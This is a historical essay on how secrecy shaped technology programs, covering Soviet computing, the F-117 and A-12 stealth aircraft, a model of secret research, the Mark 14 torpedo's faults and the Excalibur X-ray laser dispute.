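Panov's report on whether to keep computers secret was secret too, as was normal. Every Soviet agency and enterprise had a department for classified papers, supervised by the security police, and its clerks logged each document whenever it changed hands. Mark Harrison, an economic historian, compares this logging to a turnover tax, which the state collects every time goods are sold. An order sent from Moscow to every factory in a ministry was logged hundreds of times.

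*Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison, 2013) describes a Soviet secrecy system that applied to its own records. The ledgers that listed secret papers were secret, so clerks had to list the ledgers too. When one department of the KGB (the security police) in Soviet Lithuania changed hands in 1965, the outgoing and incoming officers signed for about 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of ledgers recording correspondence. American rules from the 1950s to the 1970s avoided some of this by leaving a reference to a classified document unclassified unless the reference itself revealed a secret.

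Harrison used the archive of the Lithuanian KGB to estimate the total burden of secrecy. From 1954 to 1982, managing secret files accounted for about 34 percent of the agency's surviving paperwork, more than any other peacetime activity that can be separated out. This is one of the few measurements of how much work secrecy made for a government, but it comes from a police agency, and a computer institute or a tractor factory surely handled fewer secrets. The figure also covers only the paper that archivists kept, which may include an unusually large share of the ledgers for secret files. It therefore does not show that secrecy took up a third of Soviet office work, let alone a third of Soviet engineering.

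Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes how secrecy helped the Soviet party keep control of the state but, past a certain point, made the state less capable. The leaders may have known this and accepted it because they valued their own security more than faster computers. A democratic government has less reason to make that choice, so the Soviet case probably overstates the harm secrecy does elsewhere.

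The security police also decided who could do secret work, and they considered a person's family and politics as well as their skills. In Lithuania they refused about 7 percent of applicants in 1973 and again in 1981. Harrison and Zaksauskienė, in *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy*, suggest that this vetting may have kept out talented people. Nobody knows how many it kept out of computing, but at least one person with a suspect background got through. Bashir Rameev's father had been branded an "enemy of the people", and Rameev's institute had expelled him in his second year, but the ministry still made him deputy chief designer of Strela at 32.

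### Other reasons for the lag

The Soviet Union was behind in office machinery before it had any computers to keep secret. It had no large punched-card industry and no company like IBM. In November 1953 the newspaper *Pravda* celebrated a new Soviet tabulator, a machine for processing punched cards. According to Shilov, Western firms had built better ones 15 to 20 years earlier. Computers needed the same kinds of printers and card readers, along with thousands of reliable vacuum tubes. The M-1's designers got tubes only because a mathematician in the nuclear program used his authority to obtain them.

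Weak parts remained a problem long after 1955. Kitov told Brezhnev in 1967 that Soviet magnetic tape was unreliable and scarce, that there were no modern input or output devices, and that factories shipped computers without the software to run them. He also blamed "hidden competition" among the ministries that made the computers. Central planning was partly to blame. A factory that met its quota of machines had done its job, and its customers could not switch to a supplier that included the software.

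Ministries also hindered the government's attempt to computerize the economy in the 1970s. Each built its own information system, incompatible with the others, because none wanted to share its data or its power. They would probably have guarded their data out of self-interest even without military secrecy.

The best-known explanation for the Soviet lag in computing is the decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360, a family of American computers that could all run the same programs. Lebedev and his allies opposed it and wanted to develop the next generation of machines with Western European firms. Malinovsky thinks the decision helped deprive the country of a leading position in computing. But the gap in numbers came earlier, since Kitov counted roughly 30 American computers for every Soviet one before the copies existed. The Soviet Union and its allies eventually built more than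 15,000 of the copies, which their defenders say were reliable. Copying may have kept Soviet designers permanently a step behind, but it also gave users machines that could share software.

### Missiles and bombs

The Soviet nuclear and missile programs were at least as secret as computing but did far better. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. It tested its first thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, nine months after the first full-scale American test, although it did not match the more powerful American design until 1955. In 1957 it tested an intercontinental missile and launched a satellite before the United States did either. As with the US Navy's reactors, secrecy did not stop these programs from moving quickly.

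Stalin set up special committees for nuclear weapons, for missiles, and for radar and air defense, and gave them nearly unlimited money and the right to take people and materials from the rest of the economy. At the end of 1948 the directorate that ran the nuclear program employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers. Lebedev was then building the MESM computer with a few dozen. The nuclear program also had information from spies such as Fuchs, and it was clear from Hiroshima that a bomb would work.

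Scientists in the closed laboratories may have had more freedom than their colleagues outside. The historian David Holloway has called these laboratories "islands of intellectual autonomy", where physicists could exchange ideas freely, as scientists did at Los Alamos. Loren Graham, another historian of Soviet science, thinks money mattered more than freedom. Either explanation fits the computing evidence fairly well, because the computers that weapons programs paid for were good. In 1958 Lebedev's institute built the M-40, a missile-defense computer that performed 40,000 operations a second. A few months later it finished a general-purpose machine that ran at half that speed.

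The military is the only customer for nuclear bombs, and it knows what they are for. A few hundred of them can change the balance of power even if no other industry learns anything from them. Computers became more valuable as people found more uses for them, and most of those uses were unknown in 1950. American firms moved computers from military work into business within a few years, and their customers discovered that the machines were good for payrolls and records as well as equations. Soviet users had little chance to find such uses, because few of them could get near a machine. Secrecy should therefore harm a technology like computing more than a weapon. The Soviet comparison cannot prove this, because the weapons programs also had more money.

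In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compared how the United States and the Soviet Union came to build tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In the United States, scientists and officers proposed new weapons from below and gathered support for them. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged such proposals, and leaders tended to act only after a foreign weapon had made the need obvious. They could then concentrate resources on catching up. On this account, secrecy did more harm to the Soviet Union's choice of new weapons to develop than to its efforts to match existing ones.

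Soviet computing partly fits Evangelista's account. Lebedev began his work without an order from the top, and engineers in Moscow built the M-1 almost as a private hobby. But computing got serious money only after Soviet leaders became convinced that it mattered for defense and that the West was ahead. Central control could have produced that pattern without secrecy. Evangelista's comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, because the Soviet Union had both.

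### How much secrecy can explain

Secrecy probably delayed the first Soviet computers by months at most. Lebedev finished MESM in about three years with a tiny staff, and little of his work is known to have been duplicated. The open Western literature gave Soviet designers much of what they needed. BESM was delayed longer because a rival ministry would not supply parts.

Secrecy could have delayed civilian uses for longer. Almost four years passed between MESM's completion and the announcement at Darmstadt, and during that time a factory manager or economist had no official way of knowing that Soviet computers existed. Earlier publicity might have produced more programmers and more pressure to build machines, but it could not have produced many more hours of computing. Four years is therefore an upper limit for this part of the delay, and the real figure is probably much lower.

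After 1955 the Soviet Union discussed computers openly, praised cybernetics and began to build small machines in series. *Digital Computers in the Soviet Union* (Czapla, 1962), a Czech survey kept in CIA files, estimated that the Soviet Union had about 600 computers by mid-1960. Either the country added only about 400 more by 1967, or the estimate was too high. In either case, the lag lasted more than a decade after the strictest secrecy ended, so factories, parts and planning better explain most of it.

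Some of the secrecy remained, however. Lebedev's institute formally joined the defense industry in 1961, and Malinovsky could not write about many of the military machines until the early 1990s. The fastest Soviet designs and some of the best designers thus stayed in military work, and civilian manufacturers could learn little from them. This was probably the most lasting harm from secrecy, but nobody has measured how much better civilian computers would have been without it.

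## Stealth aircraft, built in secret and hidden from their own users

The Soviet Union built bombs and missiles quickly in secret, and the United States did the same with its first stealth aircraft, the F-117. A stealth aircraft's shape and materials return very little radar energy to the enemy, so defenders usually detect it too late to shoot. After the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in 1988, officers presented it as a model of how fast a secret program can go. But the Navy's stealth bomber, the A-12, which was also a special access program, cost almost $2.7 billion without producing an aircraft.

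### From Have Blue to the F-117

Secrecy almost kept Lockheed out of a competition it eventually won. In 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for risky military research, asked for proposals for a small stealthy fighter. It did not invite Lockheed, although the company's Skunk Works, a small design group known for secret projects, had already cut the radar return of its spy planes about a hundredfold. Lockheed had done that work for the CIA and could not mention it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the company could bid only after its designer Kelly Johnson got a letter from the CIA allowing it to disclose a few details.

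Lockheed's main advantage was Echo 1, a computer program that predicted how much radar energy a given shape would send back. It could not handle curves, so the aircraft had flat panels. Northrop made similar predictions using a diffraction theory developed by a Soviet engineer, Pyotr Ufimtsev. Northrop's engineers read about it in translated Soviet journals, according to Collier's *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (2026), while the Soviet military showed no interest in using it for aircraft.

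Officials at DARPA and the Air Force dismissed Lockheed's predictions as theory until the company put a model on a radar test range. Ben Rich, who ran the Skunk Works, recalled watching a blank radar screen with a visiting officer, who saw something only when a crow landed on the model.

The Pentagon offered $20 million for two demonstrators. Rich needed another $10 million, which Lockheed's board approved in 1976 even though the company had just lost billions on an airliner. The project was named Have Blue, and its management moved from DARPA to an Air Force special projects office. Secrecy then became much stricter. Pentagon rules generally called for research to stay unclassified unless it was an unusually significant breakthrough unknown to other countries, and William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, insisted that stealth qualified for this exception.

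The first demonstrator flew on December 1, 1977, according to Ponder's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*. Both demonstrators eventually crashed, but they had performed well enough to convince the Air Force, and Lockheed got the contract to develop the F-117 on November 16, 1978. The aircraft first flew 31 months later, on June 18, 1981, and entered service on October 26, 1983, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). Lockheed built 59.

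The Air Force mostly left Lockheed alone. Its monitoring team had six officers, which Alan Brown, Lockheed's first program manager, called "delightful". Another Lockheed manager handled the contracts and paperwork, so Brown could spend his time on the aircraft. The Skunk Works had always tried to operate this way. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules* call for a tenth to a quarter of the usual number of people, very few reports and almost complete control for the manager.

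With so few people to convince, the team could change its plans quickly. It had drawn up 48 test plans, but after eight or nine months of flying it realized that it could not finish them all and still put the aircraft into service early. Lockheed and the Air Force agreed to do the essential tests first. They finished the last reports on the original plans in 1992, nine years after the aircraft entered service.

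Some of the speed had nothing to do with secrecy. Lockheed took the engines from the Navy's F/A-18 fighter, the flight-control computers from the F-16 and the navigation system from the B-52 bomber, so its engineers could concentrate on reducing the radar return. They had also learned early from Have Blue which problems would be hardest, such as hiding the hot exhaust.

RAND's *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996) examined whether ordinary programs could copy the F-117's success. It concluded that more programs should give the program office greater authority and write only a few performance requirements into the contract. These practices require trust but not secrecy. The Pentagon and Congress had imposed many of the usual controls because they did not trust contractors or one another. Secrecy therefore probably saved time mainly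 by exempting the F-117 from rules that officials could have waived for an open program, though they seldom do.

Secrecy also slowed the program. Every worker needed a clearance, which took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 people to a few thousand. Lockheed put workers awaiting clearance in a shop called "the icebox", where they made parts that revealed nothing secret. Rich said the clearance problem "held us back". The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53 percent, and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. The public had heard little of this when the program gained its reputation for running smoothly.

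### A model of secret research

Secrecy might also help by changing which projects an agency tries. In Joseph and Poznansky's model, a researcher has a risky idea and needs a pilot project to find out whether it works. The pilot can bring political blame, because it might look wasteful or hurt someone, and so can deploying the finished product. Either the researcher or her manager authorizes each step and takes the full blame for it. The other takes only a fraction, since they can say it was not their decision. In an open agency, the researcher must ask her manager before she starts the pilot, but in a secret one she can run it first and then ask him to approve the product.

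Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot project costs 15 and has a 20 percent chance of convincing the manager to deploy the product. Deployment would cost 40, and the product would then be worth 100 each to the manager and the researcher. Whoever authorizes a step bears its full cost, and the other person bears a quarter of it. If the manager approves the pilot project, he expects to gain 20 percent of 60, or 12, which is less than the 15 it would cost him, so he refuses. The researcher would bear only 10 of the deployment cost, so she expects to gain 20 percent of 90, or 18. That is more than 15, so she runs the project in secret.

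Let p be the chance that the pilot succeeds, V the value of the product if it does, c the cost of deployment, k the cost of the pilot, and x the fraction of c that falls on the other person. The manager approves an open pilot only if p(V − c) is greater than k. The researcher runs a secret one if p(V − xc) is greater than k. Because x is less than one, the researcher will secretly run some pilots that the manager would reject, even though they want the same thing and face the same costs.

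The manager also does better if he doesn't ask about pilots. In the example, a pilot he knows nothing about lowers his payoff by 3.75, but his expected net gain is still 8.25. If he finds out, he must take responsibility for the pilot or stop it. He would stop it and gain nothing. Joseph and Poznansky therefore predict that managers in secret agencies will avoid looking even when looking is free. They also predict that secret agencies will abandon a larger share of the ideas they test, but that the surviving ideas will be more radical.

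The model assumes that the public forgives an ignorant manager more easily in a secret agency than in an open one, which seems right. It also depends on researchers reporting their results honestly, though nobody can check them. Joseph and Poznansky argue that managers can find such people by choosing "unscrupulous patriots", who don't mind a controversial experiment but would hate to see a bad product deployed.

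The evidence is mainly two CIA cases. In MKULTRA, which began in 1953, the chemist Sidney Gottlieb looked for ways to control minds and had LSD given to people without their knowledge. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, set aside $300,000 for the project without the usual financial controls. One of the unwitting subjects, Frank Olson, died after falling from a hotel window. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment but did not order a wider investigation, which fits the prediction that managers avoid investigating. Gottlieb eventually decided that the drugs were too unpredictable to use, so the project did a great deal of harm without producing any technology for the country.

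The other case, the CORONA reconnaissance satellite, was a success. The Air Force had started a satellite program, but its civilian head, Donald Quarles, would not let the team build even a mockup without his approval, and he never funded the program properly. Officers then planned to cancel the satellite publicly and restart it secretly under the CIA. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and American officials became much more interested in satellites. Joseph and Poznansky treat what followed as a separate case, so CORONA can show that the manager of an open program blocked a good idea, but not that secrecy saved it.

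The model fits stealth only partly. DARPA program managers can start projects with little outside interference, and that freedom helped Have Blue. But Lockheed convinced the doubters with a demonstration and got its money by openly asking a board of directors. The strictest secrecy came afterward, when the idea already looked promising. The model is about hiding work from one's superiors, and it doesn't justify hiding it from other engineers or from the pilots who will use it.

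### Five years of flying in the dark

The Air Force operated the F-117 for five years before the Pentagon admitted in November 1988 that it existed. Each week the pilots flew from their homes near Las Vegas to Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada, and stayed for four days. They could not tell their families where they had been. Work often began an hour after sunset so that no one would see the aircraft.

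Secrecy made training harder. The F-117 has only one seat, so a new pilot went from a simulator to flying alone in the dark. Colonel Tony Tolin, who commanded the wing, said that a first flight was much easier if the pilot could see outside, and that after the plane was announced his pilots could train by day and start earlier in the evening. Two pilots died in crashes, one in July 1986 and one in October 1987, mainly because they lost their sense of which way was up, and the layout of the cockpit contributed. Darkness makes this kind of confusion more likely, but the Air Force always meant the F-117 to attack at night, so its pilots would have had to fly in the dark anyway. The plane's safety record was among the best in the Air Force.

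Secrecy probably did more harm to the officers who would have had to plan a war using the F-117. In the months before July 1990, the wing took part in two Red Flag exercises, in which pilots practice combat against a mock enemy, and one Blue Flag exercise, in which commanders practice running an air war. These were meant to fit the F-117 into war plans, more than six years after it entered service. In a war before 1988, many officers directing other aircraft would have had to learn about the F-117 in a hurry.

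Commanders who knew about the F-117 could not always use it. Ben Rich wrote in his memoir that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called off plans to send F-117s on the 1986 raid on Libya because he did not want to reveal them. The United States sent other bombers and lost one, along with its crew of two. A country may reasonably save a secret weapon for a larger war, but until then it has spent billions of dollars on aircraft that it uses only for training.

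The F-117's first combat mission, in Panama in December 1989, went badly. Two pilots were supposed to drop bombs close to a barracks to stun the troops inside. The plan changed at the last minute, the pilots misunderstood each other, and the second bomb landed 325 yards from its target. The Air Force then told Washington that both bombs had been direct hits. Both pilots belonged to the same wing and the aircraft's existence was already public, so there is little reason to blame secrecy for the misunderstanding.

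The F-117 did much better against Iraq in 1991. The Air Force sent 36 of them to Saudi Arabia in late 1990, according to DirectIndustry. They flew few of the war's sorties but struck a far larger share of the most valuable targets, according to the defense news site 19FortyFive. Congress's auditors concluded in 1997 that 41 to 60 percent of the F-117's bombs had hit, not the 80 percent the Pentagon had reported, but that was still very good.

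By the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 had been public for more than two years, and Iraqi air defenses still could not stop it. This suggests that the Air Force could have announced it earlier without losing much, at least against an opponent like Iraq. Soviet engineers might have made better use of the extra years of warning. A photograph of a stealth aircraft can give engineers clues about how to detect it, and that was the best reason for flying the F-117 only at night.

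### The Navy's A-12

In 1984 the Pentagon told the Navy to replace its A-6 attack aircraft with a stealth bomber that could fly from carriers, and to have it in service by 1994. The new bomber, the A-12, was a special access program from the start, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). It was a very difficult project, and the 1970 task force had warned that such secrecy tends to impede difficult projects.

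Two teams of companies worked on early designs. One included Northrop, which was already building the B-2 stealth bomber for the Air Force. In January 1988 the Navy gave the development contract to the other team, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which had much less experience with stealth. National Security Journal says this was because the Pentagon did not want all its stealth expertise in one company, while The National Interest's *The A-12 Avenger Stealth Project Was a $5 Billion Boondoggle* says Northrop's team dropped out.

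The A-12 contract set a target price of $4.4 billion and a ceiling of $4.8 billion. The government would pay 60 percent of any costs between the two, and the companies would pay everything above the ceiling. The first aircraft was due to fly in June 1990, 29 months after the contract. Lockheed had needed 31 months to get the F-117 from contract to first flight, after already flying two demonstrators, and the A-12 had no prototype stage.

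Engineers soon fell behind. The A-12 needed large parts made of composites, which are strong fibers set in resin, and neither company had enough experience with them. The aircraft became much too heavy, a serious problem for a carrier plane. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) put the excess at 8,000 pounds, and AIN's *McDonnell Douglas A-12 Avenger II Is Still Haunting the Courts* puts it at 30 percent of the specified weight.

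The two companies also distrusted each other. They were on opposing teams competing to build the Air Force's next fighter, and a Pentagon analyst said each held back technology that could have helped the A-12. Their schedule allowed nine months from design to assembly, when fourteen was normal. The fixed price made no allowance for unexpected costs. The companies also received regular payments that would shrink if anyone predicted an overrun, so their managers had a reason to sound optimistic.

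*The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) explains that the A-12 was so highly classified that the Pentagon office that checked contractors' cost reports on large programs could not review it. Wayne Abba worked in that office. It got access on March 26, 1990, as part of a review of four major aircraft programs. That day, an analyst looked at the data and told his boss, Gary Christle, that the contract was a disaster. Christle checked the figures and reported at once that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least $1 billion.

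But the Pentagon's head of acquisition, John Betti, did not act on the warning. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and he trusted the Navy and the companies instead. Christle was new to the A-12 only because secrecy had kept him off it. On April 26 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney announced that the program would continue. On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day the companies admitted that the aircraft would be late, fail to meet some requirements and cost more than they could absorb.

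Secrecy doesn't fully explain the failure of oversight, because people with security clearances knew about the problem earlier. A Navy cost analyst warned the program manager in March and July 1989 that the contract might go $200 million over its ceiling. That fall, staff of the Pentagon's comptroller predicted it would be $500 million over and two years late. The program manager used a lower estimate, and officials shelved the comptroller's warning. A Navy inquiry found that the companies' cost-control systems were good enough to reveal the trouble, but that managers had not used them properly. When the program manager wanted to warn the Navy's acquisition chief in May 1990, an admiral told him not to.

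Still, secrecy made it easier to ignore bad news. Officials stopped using the standard reports and passed information by word of mouth. If Christle's office had seen the figures from 1988 on, as it did for ordinary programs, Betti would have had two years of that office's reports to compare with the Navy's. The warning might have come a year or so sooner, which would have saved money but would not have made the aircraft lighter.

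Cheney refused to rescue the program, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. By then the Navy expected the work to cost $7.5 billion, and the first flight had been delayed until September 1992. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that the government had spent almost $2.7 billion (GAO 1991). About half had gone to six design and management reviews. Their records, together with other test data, filled about 125 file drawers. The rest had paid for unfinished work, including most of the drawings and tools for the first aircraft.

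The Navy still needed a stealth bomber, and officials planning the next one wanted to buy some of the A-12 technology for about $200 million. They never got the money and gave up in May 1991. GAO later warned that if the Navy waited for the lawsuits to end, it might lose its chance to use what the companies had learned about stealth.

### The claim that no court could try

The companies said that the government already knew how to build stealth aircraft and had not told them. Under American contract law, the government must not silently withhold vital knowledge that a contractor could not easily get. In 1990 the companies asked for $1.4 billion, partly on these grounds, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States*. After the cancellation they sued, arguing that the government's silence excused their failure.

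To prove this, they had to show what the Air Force had known from the F-117 and the B-2. The government gave ten members of their legal team access to the two programs, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. In a March 1993 deposition, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers were cleared to hear. Copies of the deposition circulated for a month before security officials noticed. Another deposition that July revealed more secrets. The Air Force then warned that even innocent-sounding questions could expose secret programs, and the court stopped the inquiry.

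The judge thought both sides had enough evidence to make a persuasive case. But so many facts were secret that any ruling "would be a sham", as the Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) later quoted him. In the rest of the case, the companies won $1.2 billion in 1996, but an appeals court reversed the award. In 2007 the government won, and the companies owed $1.35 billion plus interest, more than $2.6 billion in all, according to the Justice Department's *Court Rules in Government's Favor On Cancelled Navy Contract* (2007).

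In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that result. The justices held that the government could not demand its money back while using secrecy to block the companies' defense, and they left both sides with the money they already had. The Court did not decide whether the government had any duty to share highly classified knowledge, and the Federal Circuit's *The Boeing Co. v. United States* (2011) listed that question among those still open. The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, without a trial of the claim.

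The claim is plausible, but the companies had a billion-dollar incentive to make it. The F-117's makers probably couldn't have helped much with composites, since the aircraft's structure seems to have been mostly aluminum. Northrop's experience would have been more useful, because it had to learn to make large composite parts at scale for the B-2. If the Navy's contractors had seen that work in 1988, they might have predicted the weight problem before agreeing to a fixed price. But Northrop was a commercial rival, and it would have had good reason to resist sharing its methods even if no government secret had been involved.

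The missing know-how was at most one of several causes of the A-12's failure. A prototype, a realistic schedule and a contract that paid the companies' actual costs would have helped whether or not anyone shared the know-how. The F-117 had a prototype and an experienced builder, and it succeeded under the same kind of secrecy. The A-12 case does establish that the government could not show a court, or anyone else, whether its own secrecy had wrecked the program.

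### Opening special access programs

Congress began to demand more information about stealth programs while the F-117 was still secret. Only eight members knew about the programs in the early 1980s, according to Collier. In 1986 leaders of the House Armed Services Committee asked Weinberger to reveal basic cost figures for the B-2, and the defense authorization act for 1988 and 1989 required the Pentagon to disclose some of them. Supporters of more reporting said members could not debate programs they were not allowed to see. Opponents feared that more reporting would expose intelligence budgets and make secrets easier for foreign spies to obtain, according to the Congressional Research Service (1989).

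The Pentagon must still send Congress an annual report on its special access programs and notify the defense committees 30 days before starting a new one. These rules help Congress track spending, but they don't get information to the pilots and engineers who need it.

The Navy inquiry into the A-12 recommended fixing any gaps in oversight that secrecy had caused. Pentagon managers paid more attention to cost reports afterward, and by April 2000 the combined overrun on the 115 largest defense contracts was 5.5 percent. Abba credits better cooperation between government and industry. The figure doesn't show how overruns on secret programs compared with those on open ones.

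The Air Force has since become more willing to show new stealth aircraft early. It unveiled the B-21 bomber in December 2022, eleven months before its first flight, while keeping most of its technology secret. It did not reveal the F-117 until seven years after that aircraft's first flight. An aircraft that the public knows about can fly in daylight, and its future bases and crews can prepare for it openly.

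The largest recent change concerns satellites. In January 2024 John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, announced that the department had replaced a twenty-year-old classification policy for space programs. The armed forces could now move programs out of special access to ordinary Top Secret, where more commanders could learn about them and officials could more easily share them with allies and companies. The new policy removed the extra list of approved people, the barrier that kept most of the Air Force from planning around the F-117. The programs remain classified, and need-to-know still applies.

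Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone video with artificial intelligence, also began in secret. Collier writes that officials increasingly acknowledge it, although many of its capabilities remain classified. The Pentagon has not published figures showing how many programs have left special access since 2024 or whether commanders now train with new systems sooner.

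## Errors and lost knowledge in secret programs

The Pentagon's cost analysts needed one day to see that the A-12 was in trouble, but secrecy had kept the figures from them for two years. Mistakes in science and engineering can also last longer in secret programs because fewer people see the work. If each reader has a 5 percent chance of noticing a mistake, there is a 77 percent chance that five readers all miss it, and less than a 1 percent chance that a hundred do. The real gap may be smaller, because many published papers get few careful readers. But cleared readers often work on the project themselves, which makes them worse at finding its mistakes than outsiders would be.

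Secrecy can also keep a weak project funded for longer, since the officials who pay for it hear mainly from the people who run it. It can also cause a country to lose the ability to make something. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and documents do not convey. In an open industry, several firms have this knowledge, and workers take it with them when they change jobs. If a single plant makes a secret material and then stops, the skill is lost once the people who worked there are gone.

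All of this has happened in American weapons programs, though secrecy was never the only cause.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo and a secret device to set it off, the Mark 6 exploder. Warships had armor and bulges along their sides to absorb torpedo hits, but an explosion a few feet under the keel could break a ship in two. The Mark 6 was supposed to sense the ship's magnetic field as the torpedo passed underneath. It also had a contact exploder for direct hits.

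The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance ordered work on a new torpedo exploder in June 1922, and the torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, spent four years developing it in extreme secrecy, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. On May 26, 1926, the station fired two torpedoes with the exploder at an old submarine. One sank it, and the other passed beneath it without exploding. The Navy did not test the exploder again before World War II, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*.

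Crews could not study the Mark 6 exploder. According to Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020), the Navy never printed the manual and kept the original locked in a safe.

In combat the torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, so many shots passed under their targets. The magnetic exploder was meant to set off a torpedo as it passed under a ship, but it often failed or went off too early. Frederick Milford, who wrote a history of American torpedoes, explains that a torpedo still turning onto its course when it armed could set off its own exploder. When a torpedo hit the hull squarely, the contact exploder often failed too, because the impact jammed its firing pin. A captain whose torpedo did nothing couldn't tell whether it had run too deep, missed or hit without exploding.

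The Navy took 21 months to correct all of the torpedo's faults. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy did not officially announce the depth error until August 1942, eight months after Pearl Harbor. In June 1943 it ordered crews to disable the magnetic exploder, and that September it corrected the contact exploder. Many captains had already stopped trusting the magnetic exploder, so they left port with it switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land.

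The torpedo's faults were found mostly by the people who used it. In June 1942 submariners in Australia measured the depth error by firing torpedoes through a fishing net. At Pearl Harbor, crews fired torpedoes at an underwater cliff, recovered one that had not exploded, and then dropped others from a crane to test the firing pin. Workshops there made lighter pins that worked. In a memoir published by the Destroyer History Foundation, an officer whose father served at Newport recalled that the men at Pearl Harbor reached their solutions independently of the Bureau's tests.

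Money explains better than secrecy why Newport tested so little. The station was slow and expensive, and in 1937 its 3,000 workers, on three shifts a day, were making only 1.5 torpedoes a day, according to Hackaday. Few officers wanted to blow up scarce torpedoes or target ships. Secrecy did not rule out more tests, because the station had already fired two torpedoes in secret and could have fired twenty. The depth error also had little to do with secrecy, because the secret part of the torpedo was the exploder.

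Secrecy did more to slow the diagnosis. If submariners had practiced with the Mark 6 in peacetime and read its manual, they would probably have found some of its faults before the war and could have argued with the Bureau as experts. Instead, the Bureau that had designed and approved the exploder also judged the complaints about it. NavWeaps blames peacetime economies, excessive secrecy, poor communication between Newport and the fleet, and the Bureau's reluctance to accept good evidence. German submarines also went to war with a secret magnetic exploder that failed, but their commander gave up on it in mid-1940, less than a year into the war. This suggests the American delay owed more to the Bureau's stubbornness than to secrecy.

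### Excalibur

Livermore's Excalibur project tried to build a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. X-rays from the explosion would make thin rods emit powerful X-ray beams just before the blast destroyed them. In 1981 the magazine *Aviation Week* published a leaked description of the plan, in which one bomb in space would power about 50 rods, each aimed at a different Soviet missile, according to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a national missile defense, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, who still worked there after retiring, wanted Excalibur at the center of that program.

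Three days after Reagan's speech, Livermore tried the laser in an underground nuclear test, but the sensors failed. It tried again on December 16, 1983, and this time the instruments recorded a beam. Six days later Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), Teller said that three measurements were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering.

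Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear design work, thought both statements were wrong. He drafted a letter telling Keyworth that the agreement was only qualitative, that many physics questions remained, and that nobody had established a military use. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel said that Keyworth was a physicist who knew the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist."

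A year later Teller wrote to the chief arms control negotiator, Paul Nitze, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, about a much brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. No one had tested the idea in a nuclear explosion. Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely" in another letter that Batzel preferred he not send.

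The dispute was less one-sided than it sounds. In January 1984 Woodruff himself told Keyworth and other officials that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He later raised his objections in person, briefly with Keyworth and for about two hours with Nitze. GAO found that Woodruff and other Livermore managers had made claims similar to most of those he criticized, but it did not try to judge whose claims were correct.

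The beam was so intense that it interacted strongly with the device measuring it, so scientists could not be sure that they had calculated its power correctly, according to GAO's *SDI Program* (1986). The beam lit up beryllium mirrors in the device, but George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed out that the mirrors could also give off their own light when the bomb heated them, so nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser without a separate calibration. Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival in weapons design, ran their own checks and traced some of the false signal to oxygen in the mirrors.

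Livermore presented its results to the missile defense office in June 1985 and had to return with revised figures in July, about nineteen months after the December 1983 test. Before that correction, on April 23, 1985, Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed the director of the CIA, William Casey, using results that Livermore later found to be incorrect. The program's leader said Livermore had believed those results at the time, so Wood was not necessarily misrepresenting them. Woodruff said he tried to arrange a meeting with Casey to give his own view but could not.

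### How classification shaped the dispute

The public learned about the measuring error from press reports, especially a November 1985 article in the Los Angeles Times. Thirty members of Congress then asked the Pentagon to postpone the next test, called Goldstone, until Livermore had solved the problem, according to the newspaper's *30 Members of Congress Urge Delay of ‘Star Wars’ Laser Test*. The Pentagon refused, and Livermore carried out the $30 million test on December 28. The beam was dimmer than scientists had thought, according to Hecht, and later attempts to focus it failed.

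Outsiders could not judge whether the refusal was reasonable. GAO's auditors, who had clearances, reviewed the program and decided that there had been no need to delay Goldstone. They also disagreed with the newspaper's description of the problem as a design flaw in the instrument, but wrote that they "cannot explain the basis for our conclusion in this unclassified document." Readers had to decide whom to trust without seeing the evidence. There was even disagreement about whether the laser had worked at all. The Los Angeles Times' *Spate of Highly Publicized Tests* reported that leading government scientists doubted it, while GAO interviewed everyone named in the November article and found that none of them doubted it.

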